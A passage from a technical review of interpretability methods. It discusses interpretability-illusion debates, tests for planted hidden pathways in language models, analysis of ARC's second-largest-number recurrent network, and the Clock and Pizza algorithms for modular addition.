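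| Swap | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |
| Answers flipped by the trained direction | 4.2% | 74.8% |

In the residual stream, all three swaps have much the same effect. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole layer slightly helps the model. (No direction in the residual stream is ignored by every later component, so there they removed the part that three name-copying heads ignore.)

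Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard the results as facts about how the network's activations are arranged. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and there is no reason why these should exclude directions that later layers ignore. They also note that the third unit of the toy network fails the null-space test, although everyone agrees that it carries x. Removing the null-space part of that unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this new direction has only 20% of the original effect. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

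That 20% depends on a choice of scale, because Wu and colleagues use the remaining part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the definition of a swap requires, it has the full effect and the third unit passes the test. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because both leave a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one keeps, so the test can't identify the right direction in this network at either scale. This supports Wu and colleagues' criticism of the toy example, but it doesn't carry over directly to GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

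The two groups agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and flipped about 70% of answers by intervening in the residual stream and 4% by intervening in the MLP layer. They read the 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure, and warn that the lead can halve without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a steady shift of this size matters because several components often contribute to one signal, and three such shifts together would change the answer. The 4% doesn't really contradict their argument. If the MLP layer has no relevant structure, then the 46.7% is a sizeable effect without any, which is close to what Makelov and colleagues set out to show.

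Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against a second experiment, on factual recall. In it, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction trained that way may only force one particular answer, and there is no evidence that it would work for other facts.

Makelov and colleagues also discuss another reading of the GPT-2 result, in which the MLP layer might contain two signals about name position that normally cancel, and the swap changes only one of them. In the toy network the two descriptions are equivalent, since rotating the axes turns the "illusory" direction into the one that carries x. They think cancellation is unlikely in GPT-2, because the same argument would apply to nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. They also found a direction with an even larger effect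 after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. This seems to be their best evidence against cancellation, since random weights can't have learned to carry name position.

Reachability alone doesn't settle the matter. Swapping the third unit by itself gives (x, 0, x′), which no input produces either.

### Testing for hidden pathways

In a trained model, nobody knows in advance which successful interventions work by a route the model normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit activates only when the activity along some direction exceeds the highest level that any test prompt produces, so it is inactive on every prompt, much like g. The tasks were choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun and choosing "he"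 or "she".

Liu and Chen could switch the planted units off, so they knew which interventions relied on them. They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it gave the expected answer only when the planted units were on. They ran about 1.4 million interventions across 928 configurations of model, task, location and pathway.

Measuring how far the altered activations are from natural ones can fail to detect these cases. In the five-unit network with g, mean-ablating h₄ leaves the layer at a distance of 1 from the nearest reachable state and makes g fire. Resampling h₄ to the opposite value leaves the layer at a distance of 2, but g does not fire.

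Liu and Chen first tried such distances on a two-layer network with planted units. They set each detector's threshold so that it caught 90% of the harmful cases. At these thresholds, the distance measures also flagged 93% to 100% of harmless changes in the null space.

Liu and Chen then scored detectors on the language models by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, where guessing gives 0.5. Two distance measures from earlier research, one to the nearest natural example and one to a flat surface fitted through nearby examples, scored between 0.20 and 0.62. On the pronoun task both scored below 0.5 for every model, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change switch the answer, while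 a genuine success often needs a larger change.

In their own test, they instead rerun the intervention while keeping every MLP neuron in later layers within the range it takes on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, and measure how much of the answer's lead disappears. For the five-unit network, this means holding g at 0. After mean ablation of h₄, z then falls by 5, from s + 5 to s, which is two and a half times the network's normal margin of 2. In the two-layer network, the test flagged none of the harmless changes.

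In the language models, the test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their natural range. Liu and Chen call these easy cases because the test undoes exactly what the pathway does. For a harder case, they spread the pathway's effect over 128 existing neurons and kept each within its natural range, so that only the combination was unnatural. Scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. In GPT-2, the test scored 0.94 on the "is" or "are" task but only 0.54 on pronouns.

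Moving the later activations towards nearby natural patterns before applying the limits raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's "is" or "are" task. On Qwen's pronoun task, the score was still only 0.48.

The planted pathways also bear on the dispute about trained directions. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with the easily detected kinds of pathway. In 81% to 100% of the successful swaps, the planted units supplied more than half of the answer's lead. Apparently, a search for any direction that changes the output will find a hidden pathway if that pathway is the easier one. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers during the search cut the share of such swaps from nearly all to under 5%. But when they excluded the directions that carried the genuine signal from the search, most of the remaining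 successes on this task came from planted units, even with the penalty.

These results don't establish how often hidden pathways matter in unmodified models, so Liu and Chen ran the range test on such models and counted the successful interventions that lost more than a normal margin. For ordinary swaps, average-difference changes and trained directions, these were at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in most comparisons. Even when they barred the search from the main direction of variation in Pythia-6.9B, none of the search's 2,232 successful interventions failed the test.

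Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When Liu and Chen restricted the search in the same way on this model, 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task depended on neurons outside their natural range. They describe these as candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism, and other components may compensate when the test limits later neurons.

The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are good evidence against hidden pathways that push single neurons out of their range, since the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of planted cases of that kind. But it caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of activations was unnatural. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last position in the text, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention heads.

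## A recurrent network that finds the second-largest number

In a recurrent network, each neuron takes a new activation at every step, and that activation affects later steps. An ablation can therefore change a neuron's activation at one step or at every step. AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks, includes a recurrent network that reads ten numbers one at a time and has to identify the position of the second-largest. The numbers are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. The network is right on 95.3% of sequences, compared with 10% for guessing.

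The network has 16 hidden neurons, numbered 0 to 15, which all start at 0. When a number x arrives, they update together:

new h = ReLU(W_hh·h + W_hi·x).

After the tenth number, the logits are W_oh·h, with one logit for each position. The network has 432 parameters: 256 weights between hidden neurons, 16 from the input and 160 to the logits. It has no biases, so multiplying all ten inputs by the same positive number multiplies every activation and logit by that number and leaves the answer unchanged. If only one number in a sequence is non-zero, the answer depends only on that number's sign and position.

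### Neurons 2 and 4

ARC rescaled the neurons, which doesn't change what the network computes, and noticed that neurons 2 and 4 almost ignore the other fourteen. With the weights rounded, they follow these rules, where the right-hand sides use the old activations:

- new h₂ = ReLU(h₂ + h₄)
- new h₄ = ReLU(x − h₂ − h₄)

The old sum, m = h₂ + h₄, is never negative, so the new h₂ is m and the new sum is m + ReLU(x − m) = max(m, x). The sum is therefore the largest number so far, or 0 if no number has been positive. Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step ago, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it.

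Someone who couldn't read the weights could learn much of this from one simple sequence.

| Input | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| h₄ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 4 responds when the 4 arrives, and neuron 2 takes on the value one step later and keeps it. This delay is much harder to see in random sequences, because the tenth number is the largest so far only one time in ten. Otherwise, the maximum is the same as it was one step earlier. candle-mi, a software library that can analyse AlgZoo networks, automatically labels each neuron by correlating its activations with signals such as the running maximum. Whether it can distinguish those signals depends on the inputs it uses.

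The trace alone doesn't show what neuron 4 does, because a neuron that copied every positive input would produce the same row. The sequence 0, 0, 4, 0, 5 rules out copying, since neuron 4 ends at 1 rather than 5.

Three more neurons build on this pair. Again with rounded weights:

- new h₇ = ReLU(h₂ + h₄ − x)
- new h₆ = ReLU(h₂ − x)
- new h₁ = ReLU(h₂ + h₄ + h₆ − h₇ − x)

Neuron 7 computes the running maximum minus the newest number. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the previous number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that instead. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because the maximum drops only when the largest number is left out, and it then equals the second-largest.

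### What zeroing neuron 2 does

Now feed the network 3, 1, 2 and hold neuron 2 at 0 throughout.

| After input | Intact h₂, h₄ | Intact sum | Ablated h₂, h₄ | Ablated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 3 | 3 | 0, 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3, 0 | 3 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3, 0 | 3 | 0, 2 | 2 |

Zeroing neuron 2 makes neuron 4 end at 2, although the maximum is 3. This shows that the running maximum depends on neuron 2, but not that neuron 2 stores it. If neuron 2 were only a gate that kept neuron 4 from responding to smaller numbers, zeroing it would have the same effect.

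The ablation also changes neurons 6 and 7, which both end at 1 in the intact network but at 0 in the ablated one. A fall in accuracy would combine all of these effects in one number.

We learn more from ablation if we record activations as well as accuracy and use the simple sequence 0, 0, 4, 0, 0. When we hold neuron 2 at 0, neuron 4 takes exactly the same values as before, but the sum drops back to 0 one step after the 4 arrives. This is good evidence that neuron 2 keeps the value, and getting it required both the ablation and a well-chosen input.

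Zeroing pairs can mislead in another way. The ablation code in candle-mi zeroes each neuron at every step, then each pair, and computes an interaction score:

(change in accuracy from the pair) − (sum of the two separate changes).

According to its documentation, a positive score means that each neuron is independently important but the combined damage has reached a ceiling. Neurons 2 and 4 would give a positive score for a different reason. Neuron 2 gets everything it holds from neuron 4, so holding neuron 4 at 0 keeps neuron 2 at 0 too. Zeroing both is then the same as zeroing neuron 4 alone, and the score is minus the change from zeroing neuron 2, which is positive whenever neuron 2 matters.

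### One step or every step

Neuron 2 has ten activations in a run, one after each number. The early ones carry the maximum forward, while the last also feeds the logits directly. Zeroing the neuron throughout the run overwrites all ten. On the sequence 3, 1, 2, the final sum of neurons 2 and 4 depends on when we zero neuron 2.

| Neuron 2 zeroed | Final sum |
|---|---|
| Never | 3 |
| Only after the 3 | 3 |
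| Only after the 1 | 2 |
| Only after the 2 | 0 |
| After every number | 2 |

Zeroing it only at the end damages the sum more than zeroing it throughout. Zeroing it throughout removes the maximum early, and neuron 4 then responds to the 2 as a new maximum, so the pair partly recovers.

A later large number can completely undo the effect of zeroing neuron 2. Suppose we zero it once, after the k-th of ten Gaussian numbers. The final running maximum is still right if the largest number comes later, which has probability (10 − k)/10, or 1/2 after the fifth number and 1/10 after the ninth. The exact probabilities are slightly higher because neuron 2 is already 0 if all the numbers before the k-th were negative. Ablating one step at a time therefore shows when the network depends on the stored value, which a single ablation across all steps can't show.

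The last step is also the easiest to analyse, because the logits are linear in the final activations and the earlier formulas for the mean squared change apply exactly. By then neuron 2 holds the largest of the first nine numbers, which has mean 1.49 and variance 0.36. If w is its weight in some logit, zeroing it changes that logit by a mean square of about 2.56w², and replacing it with its mean changes it by 0.36w². So about six sevenths of the zero-ablation score comes from the squared mean. For neuron 4, zero is the usual value, since it is at 0 after the last number in nine sequences out of ten.

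Replacing neuron 2's activation with its mean would require a different value at each step, because the mean rises from 0 after the first number to 1.49 after the tenth.

Zeroing the neuron at every step is the right test for an analyst who wants to remove it permanently. But it is a poor way to find out what the neuron does, because each step starts from the disturbed state left by the one before, and after ten steps the activations may be far from any that the network normally produces.

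### Two numbers among eight zeros

In the comments on ARC's post, Martin Keane reported an independent analysis of this network that used both methods. When Keane kept the two largest numbers in each sequence and set the other eight to zero, accuracy rose to 100% and the internal dynamics became much easier to follow. But almost every ablation greatly reduced accuracy. Keane concluded that the network uses all of its neurons.

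The perfect score is good evidence that the network's mistakes depend on the eight smaller numbers, because the network gets the same sequences right when those numbers are set to zero. The score doesn't show that the network handles full sequences in the same way, because setting the smaller numbers to zero makes the task easier. On average, the gap between the second-largest number and the third-largest is 0.35 in a random sequence and about 1.0 once the smaller numbers are zero.

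Training also included almost no such sequences. Fewer than one random sequence in ten million has even eight numbers within 0.1 of zero. A Gaussian distribution can produce any sequence, so the resulting activations count as reachable states, but that is little reassurance when the inputs are so rare.

Zeroing can also change the right answer. If at most one of the ten numbers is positive, the second-largest is negative, and the eight zeros are all larger than it. This happens with probability (1 + 10)/2¹⁰, or about 1.1%. For example, if the largest number is 0.8 and the second-largest is −0.1, the eight zeros tie for second place and no single position is correct.

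Keane doesn't explain in the comment how the analysis treated these cases. If it kept the original labels, a score of exactly 100% would mean that the network picked a negative number over eight larger ones in about one of every hundred sequences, which is the wrong answer for those sequences. If it left these sequences out, or if the test numbers were all positive, the result is sound for the cases it covers. An analyst could avoid the problem by using only sequences with a positive second-largest number and gradually shrinking the other eight towards zero. The right answer would then stay the same throughout, and the analyst could see whether the dynamics on simple sequences carry over to full ones.

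Some evidence suggests that they do carry over. Keane sorted the neurons into groups, including "comparators", using both their behaviour and the recurrent weights. When the largest number came first, a different set of comparators fell to zero for each gap between the two numbers. When it came second, all the comparators fell to zero. ARC's rounded weights predict the same behaviour for neurons 1, 6 and 7. The table gives these neurons' activations just after the last number shown, assuming that only zeros came before.

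| Sequence | h₇ | h₆ | h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4, 0, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4, 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 6 is zero when the gap is one step, and neuron 1 is zero when the gap is two steps. Keane also found that neuron 7 performs a fairly pure comparison with the running maximum, as expected from its weights.

Another commenter on ARC's post looked at neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The input that each receives from the other hidden neurons was close to

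a(δ)·M + b(δ)·max(S, 0),

where M and S are the largest and second-largest numbers so far, δ is the number of steps since M arrived, and the coefficients a and b differ between neurons. The fit had an R² of 0.992, though nearer 0.95 for some subsets. ARC's rounded weights give exactly this form for neurons 1, 6 and 7. The recurrent input is M, unless the number left out happens to be the largest, in which case it is S, or 0 if S is negative. The coefficients are then always 1 and 0, or 0 and 1. So two people who began from recorded activations and a third group that began from the weights arrived at much the same description of these neurons.

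That description covers only part of the network. The second commenter had not examined ten of the neurons and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position. On this point, Keane reported that the hidden state moves along a spiral from step to step and that the output weights turn its angle into a position. The two possible orders of the largest and second-largest numbers produce similar spirals, separated by an offset about a quarter as large. The network uses this offset to choose between the two positions.

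The ablation results are harder to interpret. Keane's comment doesn't give the replacement value or the steps at which it was applied, and both matter a good deal for a neuron like neuron 2. Large drops from nearly every neuron support the claim that the network needs those neurons, but they don't help an analyst choose which to study first. They also average over both orders of the two largest numbers, which Keane found the network handles differently. Measuring the drop separately for each order would better test whether a neuron belongs to one mechanism or both.

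### An estimate of accuracy deduced from the weights

Someone replying to Keane asked whether the argument could become a "mechanistic estimate" of the network's accuracy, and added that this would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. By ARC's standard, an explanation of why a network performs well has to yield such an estimate. Michael Winer of ARC, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), admits that "mechanistic" has no clear definition but gives examples of what it excludes, such as assuming that the average loss is low because it was low on 100 random inputs, or that two neurons are correlated because they were correlated on 100 samples.

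ARC's smallest example is a successful analysis of a network with two hidden neurons. The network reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to identify the smaller, which is also the second-largest. From the weights, ARC proved that the difference between the network's logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and their values depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane contains the input. The network makes no mistakes in four of the wedges. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁. In these two, the coefficients agree to about one part in 2,048, so the boundary between the network's two answers is tilted very slightly away from that line.

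Gaussian pairs are equally likely to point in any direction from the origin. The error rate is therefore the share of a full circle that lies between the two boundaries:

1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the measured rate, and finding it by running random inputs would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also measures, in bits, how much of such an explanation rests on facts that could have been different. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in the four error-free wedges adds 4, and finding them nearly equal in the other two adds about 22, for a total of around 40. ARC calls an explanation a full understanding if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights, and thinks 40 plausibly meets this test.

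The 16-neuron network applies 160 ReLUs per run, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so going through them one by one is infeasible. For a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It has posed an open challenge to match sampling's efficiency on the 432-parameter network.

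Sampling is hard to beat here. An estimate from N random sequences has a mean squared error of 0.953 × 0.047/N, or about 0.045/N. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so three million multiplications are enough to run a thousand sequences, with an expected error of about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic method with the same budget would have to do at least as well on average over many similar networks, since any method can be right about one network by luck.

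Ablation doesn't provide such an estimate, because it measures the accuracy of a damaged network, usually on sampled inputs. Even a complete list of those accuracies wouldn't explain why the intact network gets 95.3%. Running random sequences through the intact network is the sampling that ARC wants to match. Running simplified sequences can establish exact facts, but only about inputs that make up almost none of the distribution.

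Keane's later work came closer. Because the network is piecewise linear, its whole run can be written as a product of matrices once we know which neurons are active at each step. Keane derived this product for each pair of positions, in both orders. The largest eigenvalue of the product had a magnitude between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number came first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when the second-largest came first. But the calculation takes the patterns of active neurons as given and covers only sequences with two non-zero numbers. To estimate accuracy on Gaussian inputs, one would also have to work out how often each pattern occurs when all ten numbers vary.

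ARC's own account of neurons 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 doesn't meet the standard either. Most of the other eleven neurons are more densely connected, and the errors from rounding the weights grow as the analysis reaches more complex neurons. ARC built a network by hand that uses all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 hidden neurons, so the trained network can't be a copy of it, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to the handmade ones. An account based on the handmade network also wouldn't explain the trained network's extra mistakes.

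The standard is useful for exposing gaps like this, but many claims about circuits don't need to meet it. The rounded weights are enough to show that neuron 2 stores a running maximum, at least approximately, even if nobody can calculate the 95.3%. A method could also produce an accurate number without producing an algorithm that a person can read. ARC accepts this, and describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

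ARC has since made more progress on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives methods that beat sampling on wide feedforward networks with random weights. They calculate the mean, variance and higher statistics of each layer's activations from those of the previous layer. Trained networks are harder because their weights have structure that this calculation doesn't account for. Winer hopes to supply that structure to the estimator as "advice", but writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. As of mid-November 2026, ARC had not posted a solution for the 432-parameter network on its blog.

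## Modular addition: removing frequencies and testing the response to inputs

Modular addition is better understood than ARC's task, because researchers have written out complete algorithms for it and can run a network on every possible input. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They used 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network first memorised those pairs and learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking.

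### Adding numbers as angles

On a clock face, 10 + 3 = 1, because the numbers stand for angles and angles wrap around when we add them. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds in much the same way.

1. The embedding, which turns each number into a vector, places the number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency: how many times the points go around the circle as a runs from 0 to 112.
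2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb and sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the logit cos(w(a + b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) · sin wc, which equals cos(w(a + b − c)). This is largest when c is the right answer.

A single circle with k = 1 barely separates the right answer, which has a logit of 1, from its neighbours, which have 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network therefore adds up the waves from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 away from it, about 2.6. Removing k = 52 would change those scores to 4 and 3.2, cutting the right answer's lead by more than two thirds.

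Much of the evidence comes from running the network on every pair of inputs and fitting waves to the recorded values. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, waves of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. The five cosines from step 3 explained 95% of the variance of the logits.

### The ablations

Nanda and colleagues then tested this account by changing the network's activations and logits. They measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of about 4.73.

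| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted waves | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only ten directions of MLP activations, two per key frequency | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

They also removed frequencies from the logits one at a time, and the loss rose considerably for each key frequency and for no others. They report that removing the key frequencies reduces performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improves it. "Slightly" is fair even though the loss fell by 70%, because raising the correct answer's logit lead by 1.2 on every pair would have the same effect, and a loss this small already implies typical leads of 15 or more.

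They turned these tests into two measures to track during training. Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only a constant and the key-frequency terms in the logits. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key-frequency terms. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing the five key frequencies should have little effect on them.

Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was therefore already moving to the wave-based method on pairs it had memorised, long before its test accuracy jumped.

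### What removing a frequency removes

For each possible answer c, the logits form a table with 113 rows and 113 columns, one entry for each pair. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this table as a constant plus 12,768 waves, such as cos wa and cos wa · cos wb. The height of the wave cos wa · cos wb is

(4/113²) · Σ logit(a, b) · cos wa · cos wb,

where the sum runs over all pairs. To remove the wave, one subtracts its height times cos wa · cos wb from every entry. Nobody can do this from a single run, because the height depends on the logits for every other pair. Zeroing a direction on one input is a different operation, which needs only that input's activations.

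The restricted loss keeps the constant and 20 waves, which are four products of sines and cosines for each key frequency. Combinations of these products include cos(w(a − b)) and sin(w(a − b)), so a low restricted loss doesn't by itself show that the logits depend only on a + b. The test in the table above kept 40 waves, presumably because it also included cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb.

To remove waves from the logits, the researchers run the network normally on every pair and then edit its outputs. No later layer receives an altered value, so neither hidden pathways nor compensation can affect the result. The other three changes in the table alter MLP activations instead.

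Every wave except the constant averages to zero over the full table, so zero and mean ablation are the same for these waves. The training pairs used for the excluded loss are only a sample of the table, but a wave's average over them typically differs from zero by no more than 1% of its height. The waves are also uncorrelated and add up to the logits, so ablation and explained variance must rank them identically when the effect of ablation is measured by squared changes in the logits. By that measure, removing the waves gives the same information as fitting them. The loss also shows whether the remaining 5% of the variance matters for getting the right answer.

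Neurons in networks trained on this task don't generally have a mean activation of zero. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31. With one training method, 20 to 50 neurons became active on every input and added a constant offset to all the logits. Setting these neurons' activations to zero had large effects, but replacing the activations with their means changed test accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

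### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described the "Clock", and found networks that seemed to use a different one. They trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. Model A had constant attention, which can only add the two numbers' vectors, while Model B had ordinary attention, which can multiply information from the two numbers. Both learned circular embeddings.

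Adding the vectors doesn't add the angles. The midpoint of the two points on the circle is

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

This point lies inside the circle, at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. It points along half the angle we want, or in the opposite direction if cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative.

To double the angle, the network can use absolute values, each of which takes two ReLUs. Taking the absolute value of each coordinate and subtracting gives

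|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · (|cos(w(a + b)/2)| − |sin(w(a + b)/2)|).

For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t, so the result is approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b)). Doing the same with axes rotated by 45° gives the matching sine. Combining the two with cos wc and sin wc, as the Clock does, gives the logit

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Pizza, because pairs with the same sum fall in opposite slices of the disc. Its logits are the Clock's logits multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. The factor is 1 when a = b and close to 0 when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. When the factor is close to 0, all the logits are small, and noise can easily change the answer. When they kept one circle of Model A's embeddings at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and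 the Clock formula about 75%.

### Why the important frequencies don't identify the algorithm

An exact Pizza would pass the restricted-loss test. We can expand its extra factor into waves:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| = 2/π + (4/3π) · cos(w(a − b)) − smaller terms.

Multiplying by cos(w(a + b − c)) gives

(2/π) · cos(w(a + b − c)) + (2/3π) · [cos(w(2a − c)) + cos(w(2b − c))] + smaller terms.

The first term is a scaled-down Clock logit. The bracket raises the logits of two wrong answers, 2a and 2b, and contains waves in a alone or b alone at twice the key frequency. Restricting the logits to the key frequencies removes those waves and leaves only the Clock term. The edited logits would look exactly like a Clock's, and the loss might well improve, even though a Pizza network produced them.

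Removing the key frequencies tells us a little more, but the result depends on how one does it. If we remove them from the table of logits, the Clock has nothing left. An exact Pizza with one circle would keep

(|cos(w(a − b)/2)| − 2/π) · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which still peaks at the right answer for about 56% of pairs. If we instead remove the ten directions of MLP activations, as in the last row of the table, both algorithms lose everything, because both send their answer through those directions. The loss of 5.27 therefore can't distinguish them.

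The fit to the whole table is better evidence. In an exact Pizza, the Clock term accounts for 8/π², or 81%, of the variance in the logits. Sager and colleagues found the same figure by fitting artificial tables, and concluded that explained variance alone can't tell the algorithms apart. That seems right when the explained variance is low. In two of their own networks, the Clock terms explained only 57% and 42%, so they checked whether adding Pizza terms improved the fit. The explained variance rose by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 for an artificial Pizza. But the 95% that Nanda and colleagues measured is well above 81%, so their network's logits can't have been purely those of a Pizza.

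The importance of individual frequencies can also change while the algorithm apparently stays the same. Sager and colleagues compared ordinary training with a version that rescales each first-layer neuron's learning signal to the same size. They found the same wave-based computation in both kinds of network. But removing the four strongest of the 15 input frequencies reduced accuracy to 44% in the ordinary networks and 73% in the rescaled ones, which had spread the computation over more frequencies.

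### Measuring the response to changed inputs

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to distinguish the algorithms without ablation. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how the logit Q for answer c responds to small changes in E_a and E_b, the embeddings of the two numbers. It is the cosine similarity between ∂Q/∂E_a and ∂Q/∂E_b, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c.

The exact Pizza algorithm uses only the sum E_a + E_b, so the two gradients are always equal and the measure is 1. For an exact one-circle Clock, ∂Q/∂E_a and ∂Q/∂E_b are unit vectors at angles w(c − b) and w(c − a). Their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to 0 over all pairs.

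Distance irrelevance uses only actual inputs. If L(a, b) is the logit of the correct answer, the measure is the standard deviation of L over all pairs with the same difference b − a, averaged over the differences and divided by the standard deviation of L over all pairs. In an exact Pizza, L depends only on the difference, so the measure is 0.

| Measure | Exact Pizza | Exact Clock | Model A | Model B |
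|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | undefined | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Distance irrelevance is undefined for the exact Clock, because its correct logit is 1 on every pair and the ratio becomes 0/0. In a trained network, a high value therefore reflects how the imperfections are distributed. It is good evidence against a Pizza but weaker evidence for a Clock. For example, the networks of Sager and colleagues, which receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together, scored between 0.976 and 0.990. Zhong and colleagues had already found that simple networks of this type score very high. The logit patterns of one such network were similar to the Clock's but not the same, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study.

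Model A's gradient symmetricity also needs careful interpretation. Constant attention makes the network treat the two embeddings almost identically, so a value near 1 reflects the architecture more than what the network learned. A better example is a wider network with ordinary attention, which Zhong and colleagues obtained after several tries. It had a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, although nothing in its design forced Pizza-like behavior.

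Ablation can help identify the algorithm if we break down the results by input. With only one circle left in its embeddings, Model A was right on 32.8% of pairs overall, but its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. Model B's accuracy with one circle didn't depend on a − b.

Model A also had three extra circles, on which numbers that were nearly opposite on its other circles were close together. Removing all three lowered its accuracy only to 99.7%. Removing one such circle from a similar network early in training lowered accuracy more, from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these circles form to compensate for the Pizza algorithm's weakness and become less useful as training continues.

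### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) question whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both follow one template, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By the exact theorem, if no two divisors share a common factor, a number's remainders determine it modulo the product of the divisors. For example, a number that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13 must be 10 modulo 91.

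A prime such as 113 has no smaller divisors to use, but each circle still narrows down the answer. Numbers 8 apart are neighbours on the circle for k = 14, and numbers 42 apart are neighbours on the circle for k = 35. A neuron tuned to one circle supports a group of neighbouring answers, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Few wrong answers are close to the right one on every circle, so adding up the support from several circles singles out the right answer.

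They also prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Suppose we draw five frequencies at random for modulus 113 and add their Clock waves with equal weight. The bound then implies a probability of at least 87% that the right answer, which scores 5, leads every other answer by more than 0.5.

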